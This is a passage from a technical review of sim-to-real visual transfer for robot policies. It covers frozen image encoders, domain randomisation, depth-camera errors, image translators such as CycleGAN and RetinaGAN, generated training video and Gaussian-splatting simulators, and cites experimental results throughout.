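Averages can also hide interactions between changes. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran six robot-arm policies from 400 matched starting states with changes to the camera, lighting, image quality, starting pose, motor accuracy and wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all together. From some states, a policy succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination, while from others it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under the combination. In one case these two groups were so similar in size that the averages showed no significant interaction, although the outcome had changed for 29%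 of the states.

For one of the policies, three quarters of the failures under a mild combination of visual changes came from starting states where the policy had passed all six separate tests. Because some policies act partly at random, Sawada and Kasahara repeated their runs, and the rates changed by only a few percentage points. A tester who saves the result for each starting state, not just the average, can make the same comparison without extra runs.

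### What frozen encoders change

In Srivastava and colleagues' houses, how much a frozen encoder helped the policy depended heavily on which encoder it was, even though such encoders have already processed photographs of many kinds of wall and bed. With all the changes, PPO scored 0.66 with DINOv2, 0.38 with I-JEPA and 0.25 with MAE, compared with 0.29 for plain PPO. MAE helped when only the goal object changed, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.58 for plain PPO, but it had the lowest score of all the agents with new surfaces.

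MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, which may reward it for representing textures precisely. That would explain its trouble with new surfaces, but the comparison with DINOv2 can't confirm it, because DINOv2 had a larger network and more training pictures. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) lists about 142 million for DINOv2 and 1.3 million for MAE. In the study, I-JEPA and MAE have the same network design but learned differently, and the difference between their results was not statistically significant after Srivastava and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

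TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 did best, scoring between 0.80 and 0.83 with all the changes in three rounds of testing, though no more than 0.50 in the most difficult house. PPO reached only 0.66 with the same DINOv2 features, but planning may not explain the difference. TD-MPC2 also uses a different learning algorithm and trains a much larger network on top of those features, and it was already better in the unchanged houses, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. The comparison with ordinary TD-MPC2 has a similar problem, because that agent received smaller images and three frames at a time instead of one. A better test would be to run the same trained agent with the planner switched off, which is possible because TD-MPC2 also learns a policy that can act without planning ahead.

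Planning with pretrained features may not be enough to handle visual changes. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that DINO-WM, which plans this way, is not robust to new backgrounds and distracting objects. Adding a network that keeps only the information relevant to control solved most of the problem. With that network on top of DINOv2, new backgrounds caused no average loss in performance, compared with a 29.4% loss when the image network learned from scratch.

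Frozen encoders may help only with kinds of visual change the agent never saw in training. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) tested DreamerV3 with a pretrained image network on a new table texture and, in a driving task, on fog, rain and darkness. This agent did much better than standard DreamerV3 under the severe changes. Under the most extreme ones, it did best on average when the last quarter of the pretrained layers kept learning.

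An earlier study by Schneider and colleagues found that frozen encoders made generalisation worse, but Jones and colleagues point out that its agents had already trained with varied colours and positions, and that the test only used new values of the same factors. A network trained from scratch can learn from such variation to ignore colour. It can't learn this in a simplified simulator with one flat colour per surface, so that setting is closer to the conditions in which pretrained features helped.

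Random colour changes during training were less useful. After 150,000 steps, the PPO agents trained with them were 20 points ahead of plain PPO when surfaces, lighting, sky and objects all changed. After 300,000 steps their lead was 6 points, which could be chance. Their score in the changed houses had fallen from 0.47 to 0.35, while their score in the training houses had risen. Testing only at the end of training would have missed this drop, which is a good reason to save and test a few earlier versions of a policy too.

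### Testing the move from bare to detailed scenes

Srivastava and colleagues replaced one textured house with another, whereas an agent trained in a simplified simulator must go from images without grain, joints or reflections to real floors that have them. Its network was not trained to ignore these patterns, so its performance could drop more than the table shows, and the factors could rank differently.

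The closest evidence comes from Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*. Their simulated robot knows where its goal is and needs the camera to avoid obstacles. The policies were trained on frozen encoders in a single room without a textured floor. Two of the encoders in the table below were ready-made, and the researchers trained the other two on their own images to produce similar features for matching images. For the standard contrastive encoder, a match was an altered copy of the same image, while for the geometry-guided encoder it was the view from the same robot position in a different-looking room. The geometry-guided encoder's training also used laser distance readings to avoid separating two images too strongly if their surroundings had a similar shape.

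| Frozen encoder | Training room | New plain colours | New rooms, plain floors | New rooms, textured floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 93% | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| DINOv2 | 82% | 43% | 37% | 15% |
| Standard contrastive | 82% | 39% | 51% | 46% |
| Geometry-guided | 84% | 83% | 78% | 49% |

DINOv2 lost 39 points when one set of plain colours replaced another. It lost another 22 points on textured floors, although those scenes also had different lighting and reflections. Comparing only the bare room with the detailed ones would have made textures seem responsible for the whole drop. The geometry-guided encoder led the standard one by 27 points on plain floors but by only 4 on textured floors, which is less than the typical variation between training runs.

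To adapt the test, a team could start from the detailed scene and add a switch for each kind of detail, such as floor textures, wall textures, shading, shadows, finer meshes and extra objects. The collision shapes should stay the same whichever details are on. The team should repeat Srivastava and colleagues' three checks and also confirm that the goal is visible from the same places, since an extra chair can hide the kettle without blocking the way.

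The first test should only recolour the bare scene, to measure the effect of unfamiliar colours. Later tests should add each detail to the bare scene by itself, then remove each detail from the full scene by itself. Both directions are necessary because details can interact. If floor textures and shadows lower the agent's score only when they appear together, adding them separately would have no effect, but removing either from the full scene would restore the score. Each kind of detail also needs several versions, such as five floor textures, or the result may depend on the particular texture chosen.

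Training a second agent in the detailed scene and testing it in both scenes also helps. If it does well in the full kitchen where the first agent fails, the kitchen is manageable and the first agent's training caused the failure. If both agents do badly there, the full kitchen may be harder, in which case part of the apparent transfer gap isn't caused by the detail missing from the first agent's training.

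These tests need little computing time compared with training. With six kinds of detail, there are 14 versions of the scene: the bare one, the full one, six with one detail added and six with one removed. At 25 starts and 200 steps each, that is at most 70,000 steps for one choice of textures and colours. Even a renderer as slow as NavVerse's, at about 20 frames per second, would draw them in about an hour. All 64 combinations would take about four and a half hours, so a team could test every combination without having to choose an order.

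## Varying the simulator's appearance during training

Once a developer knows which visual changes hurt a policy, the most direct remedy is to make the same changes during training. If the robot fails when the walls are a new colour, the simulator can repaint them thousands of times, until no particular colour helps to predict where the kettle is. This method is called domain randomisation, and half of the robot-arm agents in the distractor tests trained with it. It suits simplified simulators because the variations don't have to look real, and random flat colours take almost no extra time to draw.

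### The algorithm and its objective

Domain randomisation adds little to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Draw appearance settings at random, such as a colour or texture for each surface, the brightness of each light and a small shift of the camera.
2. Apply them to the simulator, leaving the layout, physics and reward alone.
3. Run the current policy for an episode and render every observation with those settings.
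4. Update the policy from the rewards, as usual.
5. Go back to step 1.

A simulator with a thousand environments can give each one its own appearance settings, so that every update averages over many appearances. Some developers also change the settings within an episode. Xue and colleagues' door-opening simulator changes the material of one of the surfaces about once a second.

Let ξ stand for one complete set of settings, p for the distribution from which the program draws it, and O_ξ for the observation function that results. Training then maximises

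J_p(π) = E[J(π, O_ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

which is the policy's average return over all the looks, weighted by how often each occurs. Developers often vary friction and mass in the same way, but that changes the transition function T.

Varying the simulator's appearance weakens a shortcut, as the earlier red kettle example shows. With a colour weight of 1.5 and a shape weight of 0.5, the robot turned the correct way 99% of the time. If the simulator now paints the kettle and a box opposite it at random, the colour signal points the wrong way in half the episodes. The score is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 when the signal is right and −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 when it is wrong. The robot turns the correct way 99% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, or about 51% overall. On average, the updates now lower the colour weight and raise the shape weight, since following the colour is right only half the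 time.

Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well on it and still fail in some settings. For example, a policy that succeeds in 95% of bright kitchens and 40% of dim ones averages 89.5% if one kitchen in ten is dim. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average.

### Early results with unrealistic images

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used reinforcement learning without any real images to teach a small drone to avoid collisions indoors. They built nine simulated hallways for training and randomly varied the wall textures, lights and furniture. The images were far from realistic, but Sadeghi and Levine reasoned that varying them more widely would make the set more likely to capture the properties of real hallways. The real drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions in one university building, and 55 metres with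 4 collisions in another that had narrower, glossier hallways.

Real flights are slow and hard to repeat, so the simulators were compared on a simpler task, marking the free space in 620 real images. A network trained on the randomised hallways did better than one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings. But the scan covered only one hallway, so it had less variety in layout as well as appearance.

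Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, went further and used only flat colours, gradients and checks. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train a network to estimate an object's position. Its average error on real webcam images was about 1.5 cm, and a robot that used these estimates with ordinary planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

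Accuracy dropped sharply when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When they still varied the textures but left other objects off the table during training, the error on real images with such objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

### Why covering the real world is not enough

Domain randomisation varies the simulator in the hope that the network will handle the real world as one more variation. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that the policy will be able to perform in the target setting if the training range covers that setting. This condition is hard to check for images and doesn't always hold.

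A developer can measure real friction and check whether it lies within the training range. This is harder for appearance, because a real photograph doesn't come with a list of renderer settings to compare, and there may be no settings that would reproduce it. Varying the colours, for example, won't produce a mirror if the renderer can't draw reflections. Sadeghi and Levine's drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, and no such surface had appeared in training. *RoboRender* (2026), which proposes generating realistic video instead, argues that ordinary randomised images are incoherent and still fail to match real materials and lighting.

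Agents can fail even on a setting inside the training range. Some of the Jaco agents trained by Dai and colleagues struggled with the simulator's plain look, although it should have been one of the possible random looks. A likely reason, offered in *Physical AI*, is that a range helps little if the program almost never draws settings near the true ones.

If a scene has five surfaces, each with random amounts of red, green and blue, 15 random numbers determine its look. The chance that every number falls within a tenth of the full range of its value in a particular look is at most 0.2¹⁵, or about one in 30 billion. Dai and colleagues trained for at most about 20 million steps, so their agents probably never saw an image close to the plain scene and had to generalise to it. The other three types of randomised agent did so and succeeded at least 98% of the time, so seeing a look in training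 isn't strictly necessary either.

Dai and colleagues also tested kinds of change that they had left out of training. Their randomisation altered colours and textures, but not the light on the target, the reflections or the camera position. The table gives success rates for agents that received joint readings.

| Test | Fetch, standard | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, standard | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
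| Main light dimmed | 32.5% | 98.3% | 58.7% | 44.2% |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0% | 98.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Noise added to the image | 98.8% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 89.6% |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0% | 15.3% | 39.9% | 35.6% |

Training with random colours protected both robot arms against reflections, but only Fetch against dim light. It gave almost no protection against a shifted camera, which changes where things appear and not just their colour. Robustness to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

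### What the DoorMan comparison can show

Xue and colleagues tested how much visual variety their door-opening humanoid, DoorMan, needed during training. One version is directly relevant to simplified simulators because it kept the same geometry but made every surface a default reflective grey. Other versions used random solid colours, or realistic materials drawn from 10% or 100% of a large collection. Lighting was varied by surrounding the scene with panoramic pictures of indoor and outdoor places, which lit it and formed its background. The simulator had more than 5,000 of these pictures.

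The table gives success rates on three types of door. According to the paper, each setting had 120 trials with unseen doors. The percentages fit 120 trials per type rather than 40, since 10.8% is 13 out of 120 but not a whole number of successes out of 40.

| Surfaces in training | Varied lighting | Push door with lever | Pull door with lever | Push door with bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | No | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
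| Random solid colours | Yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% of materials | No | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of materials | Yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 100% of materials | No | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% of materials | Yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

These trials were almost certainly simulated, though Xue and colleagues don't say so explicitly. The last row matches the 80.8% to 85.8% that the policy reached at the end of its simulated training, and the paper reports the physical robot's 83% success rate separately. It also describes simulated tests with textures not used in training. The table therefore measures transfer to new surfaces in the same renderer. The grey-trained policy's performance on a real door is unknown, but there is little reason to expect it to be better than in simulation.

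Missing texture alone can't explain why the policy in the first row failed. The grey version it trained on also lacked variety in its surfaces and lighting. Random solid colours have no texture either, but with varied lighting they raised success from 5–20% to 66–70%. Variety seems to matter a great deal, although the solid-colour version still had detailed pictures in the background and reflections of them on shiny surfaces.

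Lighting is the easiest factor to isolate because two pairs of rows differ only in lighting. With all the materials, varying it added 8 to 25 points. With a tenth of them, it added 21 and 27 points on the lever doors but only 1 on the door with a bar. These gains may come partly from the changing background. *VLK* (2026) reports a similar simulated comparison for a humanoid that walks using a camera. The humanoid succeeded 41% of the time with no variation in training, 48% with a varied camera, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. The test also varied the lighting and camera, so training on those factors was bound to help.

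When the lighting varied, using all the materials instead of a tenth of them raised the success rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. With 120 trials, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so these differences could be partly due to chance. A developer short of GPU memory might reasonably start with the smaller collection.

Fully separating the effects of texture, surface variety and lighting variety would take eight combinations, and the table covers four. The most useful untested combination is one fixed set of realistic materials under fixed lighting. If the lack of texture were the main problem, an agent trained that way should do well.

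A robot-arm experiment comes close to this test. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to stack cubes by imitating 150 demonstrations on a real robot, so its training images were real but all showed the same table. It succeeded in all 20 trials on that table, but in only 1 of 20 when they added a patterned tablecloth. A policy trained on randomised simulated images succeeded in all 20 trials both with and without the tablecloth. Its larger set of 2,000 demonstrations may have helped, but the first policy clearly didn't fail for lack of realistic texture.

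Realistic textures still seem to have some value of their own. In DoorMan, replacing solid colours with the full set of materials added 15 to 18 points under varied lighting. Xue and colleagues credit both the richer materials and the richer lighting of modern renderers. The materials are the more likely cause, because the lighting varied in both versions. The simulated test may also have favoured the materials, since its surfaces were textured too. Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on real photographs, and found that 1,203 realistic textures worked much better than random colours and patterns.

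### Harder learning, more rendering and lost cues

Varying the physics widely tends to make a policy cautious. If the floor may be wet or dry and the robot can't tell which, driving slowly on both may give the best average reward. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how closely a humanoid followed a commanded forward speed after training with three ranges of physical variation. The error was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one.

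Changing the colour of a wall doesn't change the right action, so a single policy can be best for every colour if the network can work out the state from each version of the image. The policy still has to compromise when two versions produce the same image but need different actions. For example, if the camera may be 10 cm to either side of its usual place, a kettle in the middle of the picture may not be straight ahead of the robot. Extreme lighting can also hide the kettle.

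Even when one policy can handle every appearance, it takes longer to learn. Dai and colleagues found that their randomised agents needed more experience, and the Jaco agents without joint readings kept improving for much longer than the rest. The extra training offsets some of the time that a simplified simulator saves. If training takes three times as many frames, a simulator that runs twice as fast as the original saves no time overall.

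Random textures also take up memory and setup time. *ORRB* (Chociej, Welinder and Weng, 2019) describes a renderer that OpenAI designed for randomisation and used to train a robot hand. It stores meshes and textures once and keeps only the random settings separate for each image. It drew 1,342 frames per second on one GPU of that time with materials, lights and cameras all varying, but only 3,514 on four, because the CPUs could not prepare images fast enough. Newer batch renderers are far faster, but developers should still time them with randomisation switched on.

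DoorMan's image-based training took 1,536 GPU-hours. This total includes ordinary rendering and the image network, so it is only an upper limit on the compute used for randomisation.

Randomisation can also remove a cue that the task depends on. If the robot must fetch the red kettle and leave the blue one, a simulator that paints kettles at random makes the task impossible. Tobin and colleagues randomised the colours of all objects, which suited a network that had to recognise a shape. Dai and colleagues kept the target red and varied everything else. ORRB has a component that varies materials only slightly around measured colours.

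Garcia and colleagues also kept the colour changes small, because their robot had to tell coloured cubes apart. On a colour circle numbered from 0 to 1, pure red is 0 and pure yellow is about 0.17. They shifted each cube's hue by up to 0.05, so red went no higher than 0.05 and yellow no lower than 0.12. With shifts of up to 0.10, red could reach 0.10 and yellow 0.07, and the network could no longer reliably tell them apart by hue. In their tests, large shifts made the network confuse the cubes, while very small ones left it too sensitive to real variation.

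### Choosing the ranges

Properties that can be measured need less randomisation. For a robot that manipulates objects, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes locating the real camera with printed markers, matching the simulated view to it, and varying the simulated camera only slightly around that position. The simulator randomises lighting and surfaces, which are harder to measure, using 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures. The paper says these ranges were not extensively tuned and leaves a more systematic choice to future work.

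Garcia and colleagues had already tried a systematic way to search for good ranges of variation without robot trials. They took 250 real photographs of three cubes in known positions. They trained a small network to locate the cubes in simulated images, repeated this with different ranges, and kept the ranges that gave the smallest error on the photographs. With no variation, the average error was 7.6 cm. Random realistic textures reduced it to 2.5 cm, and varying the lighting, cube colours and camera as well reduced it to 1.3 cm. Varying the lighting alone did not help, unlike in DoorMan, where changing the lighting also changed the background.

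The same ranges then worked on the physical robot. Across seven tasks, policies trained only with simple image adjustments, such as changes of brightness, never succeeded. Adding random textures raised the success rate to 57%, varying lighting and object colours raised it to 70%, and varying the camera raised it to 93%. These policies learned by imitation, but the test concerns recognising and locating objects, which a reinforcement-learning policy must also do. The gain from varying the camera agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that spatial variation was more important than purely visual changes.

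If the target is a richer simulator, this test takes even less work, because the simulator can supply the detailed images and exact positions. In an afternoon, a developer could render a few hundred views of the full kitchen, train a network to locate the kettle in randomised flat images, and compare randomisation ranges. The test views must come from different scenes than the final evaluation, or the chosen ranges may suit only those scenes.

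*Physical AI* describes another option, which is to start with narrow ranges and widen each one automatically whenever the policy does well enough in simulation. This makes learning easier at first, but success in simulation doesn't show whether the ranges are getting closer to the real images.

Different faults in the ranges leave different signs:

| Fault | What the developer would observe | What to try |
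|---|---|---|
| Too little variety | High success on the training looks, low success on new ones | Widen the factor that causes the drop, or add a new kind of variation |
| Expected look too rare | High success on random looks, low success on the plain or expected one | Use that look in a fixed share of episodes |
| Learning too hard | Low success in training that is still rising slowly | Train longer, widen the ranges gradually or use a larger network |
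| Needed cue lost | Low success in training that stops rising, with similar objects mixed up | Narrow the range of that cue |
| Effect missing from the renderer | Failures at glass or other particular surfaces, whatever the ranges | Add the effect, or use another sensor |

Low training success can have several causes, so the developer should hold one factor constant at a time and retrain. For example, if success recovers when the kettle's colour stops varying, the policy probably needed that colour. The comparison is fairer when both runs have the same layouts. *InstructMove* (2026) ensures this by reusing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

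## Making simulated and deployment images look alike

Domain randomisation leaves the gap between simulated and real images in place and trains the policy to cope with it. Developers can also try to narrow the gap. They can give the policy depth images or object masks instead of colour images, use another neural network to redraw one kind of image in the style of the other, or replace the simple renderer with a realistic one. If the realistic renderer is fast enough, there may be little reason to simplify the images.

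### What depth cameras get wrong

A stereo depth camera has two lenses a few centimetres apart. Its software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point shifts between them, a distance called the disparity. Nearby points shift more, so the disparity gives the depth:

z = f · b / d

Here z is the depth, f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels. If the software misjudges the disparity by a small amount e, the depth is wrong by about

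error in z ≈ z² · e / (f · b)

Suppose f is 400 pixels, b is 5 cm and e is a tenth of a pixel. The error is then 5 mm for a kettle 1 metre away and 8 cm for one 4 metres away. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) reports measurements from a real camera in which noise also grows roughly as the square of the distance.

The matching fails on shiny or transparent surfaces and on blank walls, which have nothing distinctive to match. Where it fails, the camera returns no value and leaves a hole in the image. For a robot arm at its usual working distance, the same paper predicts that a camera on the wrist has less noise than one that views the arm from outside (0.19 mm versus 2.86 mm) but more holes (16.4% of pixels versus 2.1%). Cameras also return false points around the edges of objects, between the object and the background.

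Adding random noise to the simulator's perfect depth reproduces only part of this. *StereoEngine* (2026) describes two-armed robot policies trained on simulated 3D points with 4 mm of random noise added to each. The policies failed every task on the real robot, and changing the amount of noise made no meaningful difference. The paper attributes the failures to the missing regions, edge errors and material-dependent holes that simple noise does not imitate.

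Some papers imitate sensor faults more elaborately. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) combines noise that grows with distance, random holes and extra holes wherever the depth changes abruptly. For a walking humanoid, *Now You See That* (2026) applies eight operations in sequence. The first merges the views of two simulated cameras, leaving holes where only one has a clear view, and later ones add smooth patches of noise and dead pixels. *StairMaster* (2026) also shifts the image randomly between frames to imitate the jolts of a four-legged robot's feet on stairs. *RealD²iff* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add realistic sensor errors to simulated depth.

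The alternative is to clean up the real images. The robot in *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) runs a neural network for stereo matching, and the resulting depth was clean enough for a policy trained on perfect depth. This takes computing time on the robot. In *Point Bridge* (2026), a learned stereo network coped well with reflective surfaces but ran at 5 images per second, compared with 15 for ordinary depth cameras. Five images per second may be enough for slow grasping, but a running robot needs more. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) uses depth at 50 images per second. It adds noise and artificial patches in the simulator and uses an algorithm to fill in missing areas.

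Even perfect depth images leave out colour. In tests with *RoboRender*, policies that learned from simulated depth alone succeeded 10% to 30% of the time on three sets of real tasks, while policies that learned from realistic colour video succeeded about 70% of the time. When the task was to pick the green marker out of three, the depth policy succeeded 30% of the time, which is about what choosing at random would give. But the comparison may exaggerate the value of colour, because a network estimated the real depth from colour images, and its errors could have caused some of the failures.

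### Object masks

A segmentation mask labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. The simulator can produce masks exactly because it stores which object each triangle belongs to, and repainting the kettle leaves its mask unchanged. This is why the mask-based agents of Blüml and colleagues played Boxing equally well in either colour. A real robot, however, needs a separate network to produce the masks. If that network labels a red towel as a kettle, the policy will send the robot to the towel.

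A mask also lacks shading and surface detail, so developers may want to supply it together with the colour image. *RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) gave both to a robot policy that had to grasp a particular cup, can or bottle from a bin. The policy succeeded 92% of the time in plain simulation but only 19% on the real robot. The mask showed which object to grasp, but the policy still depended on the colour image for the rest of the task.

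### How translators lose objects

Ho and colleagues' main remedy was to translate the simulated images into realistic ones before the policy trained on them. Their method builds on CycleGAN because it needs only a set of simulated images and a separate set of real ones. A translator would be easy to train if every simulated image came with a photograph of the same scene from the same position, but such pairs are rarely available for real scenes.

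CycleGAN trains two translators, G from simulated to real images and F from real to simulated. Each is paired with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell translated images from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce images that its discriminator classifies as genuine. This makes the translated images realistic but doesn't force them to keep the content of the originals. For example, G can translate a simulated image of a kettle on a worktop into a realistic image of an empty worktop, and its discriminator can still classify the result as genuine.

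CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which penalises the translators if an image changes on a round trip:

cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x|² + average of |G(F(y)) − y|²

Here x is a simulated image and y a real one. If G erases the kettle, F can't redraw it in the right place, so the loss rises. But a kettle that covers 1% of the image adds little to an average over all pixels. G can also hide the information F needs to redraw the kettle in a faint pattern. Or G might move the kettle 20 pixels to the left and F might move it back, which gives zero cycle loss. The simulator would still reward the robot for reaching the kettle's original position, so the policy would learn to reach 20 pixels to the right of the kettle in the translated image.

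Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *RL-CycleGAN*, added a loss based on the task. Their robot learns a Q-function, which takes an image and a possible action and estimates the future reward. An image should give the same estimate before translation (q₁), after translation (q₂) and after the round trip (q₃):

task loss = (q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)²

If reaching left has an estimated value of 0.9 when the kettle is there and 0.1 once G has erased it, the first term alone adds 0.64 to the loss. New lighting or a new wall colour should add almost nothing. One Q-function handles simulated-looking images and another handles realistic ones. The second also learns from recorded real grasps, which should discourage G from drawing objects in the wrong place. Q-functions that give the same value for everything would also make the loss zero, so Rao and colleagues check how well the Q-functions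 perform during training.

RetinaGAN uses an object detector instead. The detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and the loss penalises any change in the boxes or labels between versions of an image. Because the detector does not depend on the task, Ho and colleagues could reuse the grasping translator for pushing a bottle without new real images. This raised success from 0 to 9 out of 10 attempts. But training the detector required 81,000 labelled real images and 625,000 simulated ones.

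### Grasping results from 2020

Both teams used reinforcement learning to train grasping policies on translated images and tested them on real robots. Rao and colleagues' robot was allowed to grasp any object in the bin, while Ho and colleagues' robot had to grasp a specified object.

| Training images | Any object | Chosen object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 21% | 19% |
| Randomised simulation | 37% | 41% |
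| Translator without cycle loss | 29% | not tested |
| CycleGAN | 61% | 68% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% | 69% |
| RetinaGAN | not tested | 80% |

The cycle loss made the largest difference. Without it, the translator added and deleted objects, and the policy did worse than one trained on randomised images. Even with this loss, CycleGAN deleted some objects. In a separate door-opening task, it distorted the room and the position of the door so badly that Ho and colleagues considered the resulting policies unsafe to test.

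RetinaGAN's lead over the earlier translators is less certain. Each figure in the last column comes from 90 grasps, and the lead of 11 or 12 points is slightly less than two standard errors. RL-CycleGAN may also have been at a disadvantage because its task loss was trained on grasping any object.

These translators needed a lot of real data. The results above used 580,000 real grasping episodes for the first robot and 135,000 for the second. With only 10,000 episodes, RetinaGAN reached 47%, hardly better than the 41% from randomised images, which need no real data. It reached 66% when the policy also trained directly on the real grasps.

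### Translating on the robot instead

*VR-Goggles for Robots* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2018) instead converts each real camera image into the simulator's style before passing it to a policy trained on ordinary simulated images. This direction suits a simplified simulator because turning speckled granite into flat grey only removes detail, whereas the reverse requires inventing it.

It also doesn't slow training, whereas a translator that produces realistic images has to process every training image. The robot must instead run the translator continuously. Each new place needs about 2,000 photographs and its own translator, but the policy stays the same.

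A robot receives a stream of images, so the translations must also be consistent over time. Translators shrink an image internally, say by a factor of 4, and then enlarge it again. Moving the input by 4 pixels then moves the output by 4 pixels, but moving it by 1 or 2 can change the output's colours and patterns, so the kitchen wall could flicker as the robot drives past. Zhang and colleagues added a shift loss, which trains the translator to give the same result whether the image is shifted before or after translation. This loss needs no training video and adds no computation on the robot.

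If the deployment images come from a richer simulator, translation is much easier because the developer can render the same kitchen from the same position in both simulators and train the translator on the matching pairs. The training loss then penalizes an erased or misplaced kettle directly, so no cycle loss is needed.

### Generated video for imitation

Recent systems use video generators, which produce much more convincing scenes than the translators of 2020. RoboRender takes simulated depth video, pictures of the robot arm and a written description of the scene, and produces realistic colour video from up to three cameras. The depth video fixes where everything is, so the simulator's recorded actions still match the generated video.

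Its developers trained robot policies on this video and tested them on eight real tasks. The policies succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 10% for plain simulated images and 20% for randomised textures and lighting. Only RoboRender's policies ever opened the fridge or the drawer, whose handles looked much like the surfaces around them.

Part of the advantage came from RoboRender's ability to add clutter that was not in the simulation. The other training sets had no such clutter. On four pick-and-place tasks, RoboRender led randomisation by 68% to 33% when the table was cluttered, but only by 80% to 70% when it was clear.

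*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) automates more of the process. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reconstructs a scene from a photograph and writes a program that performs the task in simulation. A video generator then makes the simulated recording look realistic. To train the generator, the agent rebuilt existing robot recordings in simulation, which produced 1,884 matching pairs of real and simulated video.

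One comparison used 50 demonstrations per task on three real tasks, with 30 trials of each. A pretrained policy called π0.5 succeeded 28% of the time after training on plain simulated images, 60% with generated video and 62% with real demonstrations. The two synthetic sets contained the same movements, so the 32-point difference between them comes from the images alone. With 200 generated demonstrations, success rose to 86%.

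Generated video can still disagree with the simulation. Wang and colleagues checked whether each event happened to the right object and within half a second of when it happened in the simulator. This was true of 95% of events with their own generator and 55% with RoboRender. They also report drift in long videos and inconsistencies between cameras.

The policies in both studies learned by imitation. Using this kind of video for reinforcement learning would be difficult because RoboRender generates 81 frames at a time from depth video that already contains the robot's movements, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs each image before it can choose its next movement. Generation is also slow. The fastest version takes 4.29 seconds per clip on an H200, a data-centre GPU, which is about 19 time steps per second. At that rate, 100 million steps would take two months.

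### How Gaussian splatting works

Gaussian splatting draws realistic images fast enough for reinforcement learning. It represents a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs instead of triangles with textures. Building and drawing a scene takes five steps:

1. Someone photographs or films the place from many positions. Software works out where the camera was for each picture and estimates a rough cloud of points on the visible surfaces.
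2. The program puts a blob at each point. Each blob has a position, a size, a stretched shape, an orientation, an opacity and a colour, which may vary with the viewing direction.
3. To draw an image, the program flattens each blob into an ellipse in the picture, sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back.
4. It compares the result with the real photograph from that position and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It also adds blobs where detail is missing and deletes ones that contribute little.
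5. After many repetitions, the program can draw the scene from new positions, as long as they are fairly close to the original ones.

The colour of a pixel is

colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

where c₁ and α₁ are the colour and opacity of the nearest blob at that pixel. If a red kettle blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a wall blob with opacity 0.5, the pixel is 60% red and 20% wall colour, and blobs further back supply the remaining 20%. The program never computes shadows or reflections, because the photographs already contain them. This makes drawing fast, but it also fixes the lighting.

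### GaussGym and GS-Playground

*GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) combines splatting with a fast physics simulator. On one RTX 4090, it runs 4,096 robots at 100,000 simulator steps per second, with 640 × 480 images. The robot's controller runs at 50 Hz but its camera runs at 10 Hz, so the simulator draws a new image only every fifth control step, or at most about 20,000 images per second.

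The robots share 128 scenes at a time, out of about 2,500 that came from phone scans, existing datasets and AI-generated video. The camera's benefit depended on this variety. In simulated tests on tall stairs, a four-legged robot with a colour camera reached its goal 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a robot without a camera. When the robot with the camera trained on only a tenth of the scenes, its success rate was 67%.

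In another simulated test, the robot lost reward for stepping on a yellow patch of floor. The colour policy walked around the patch, while a depth policy walked through it. Escontrela and colleagues also showed a real robot climbing stairs without further training, but it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. They give no success rate for the real robot and describe visual transfer as largely unsolved.

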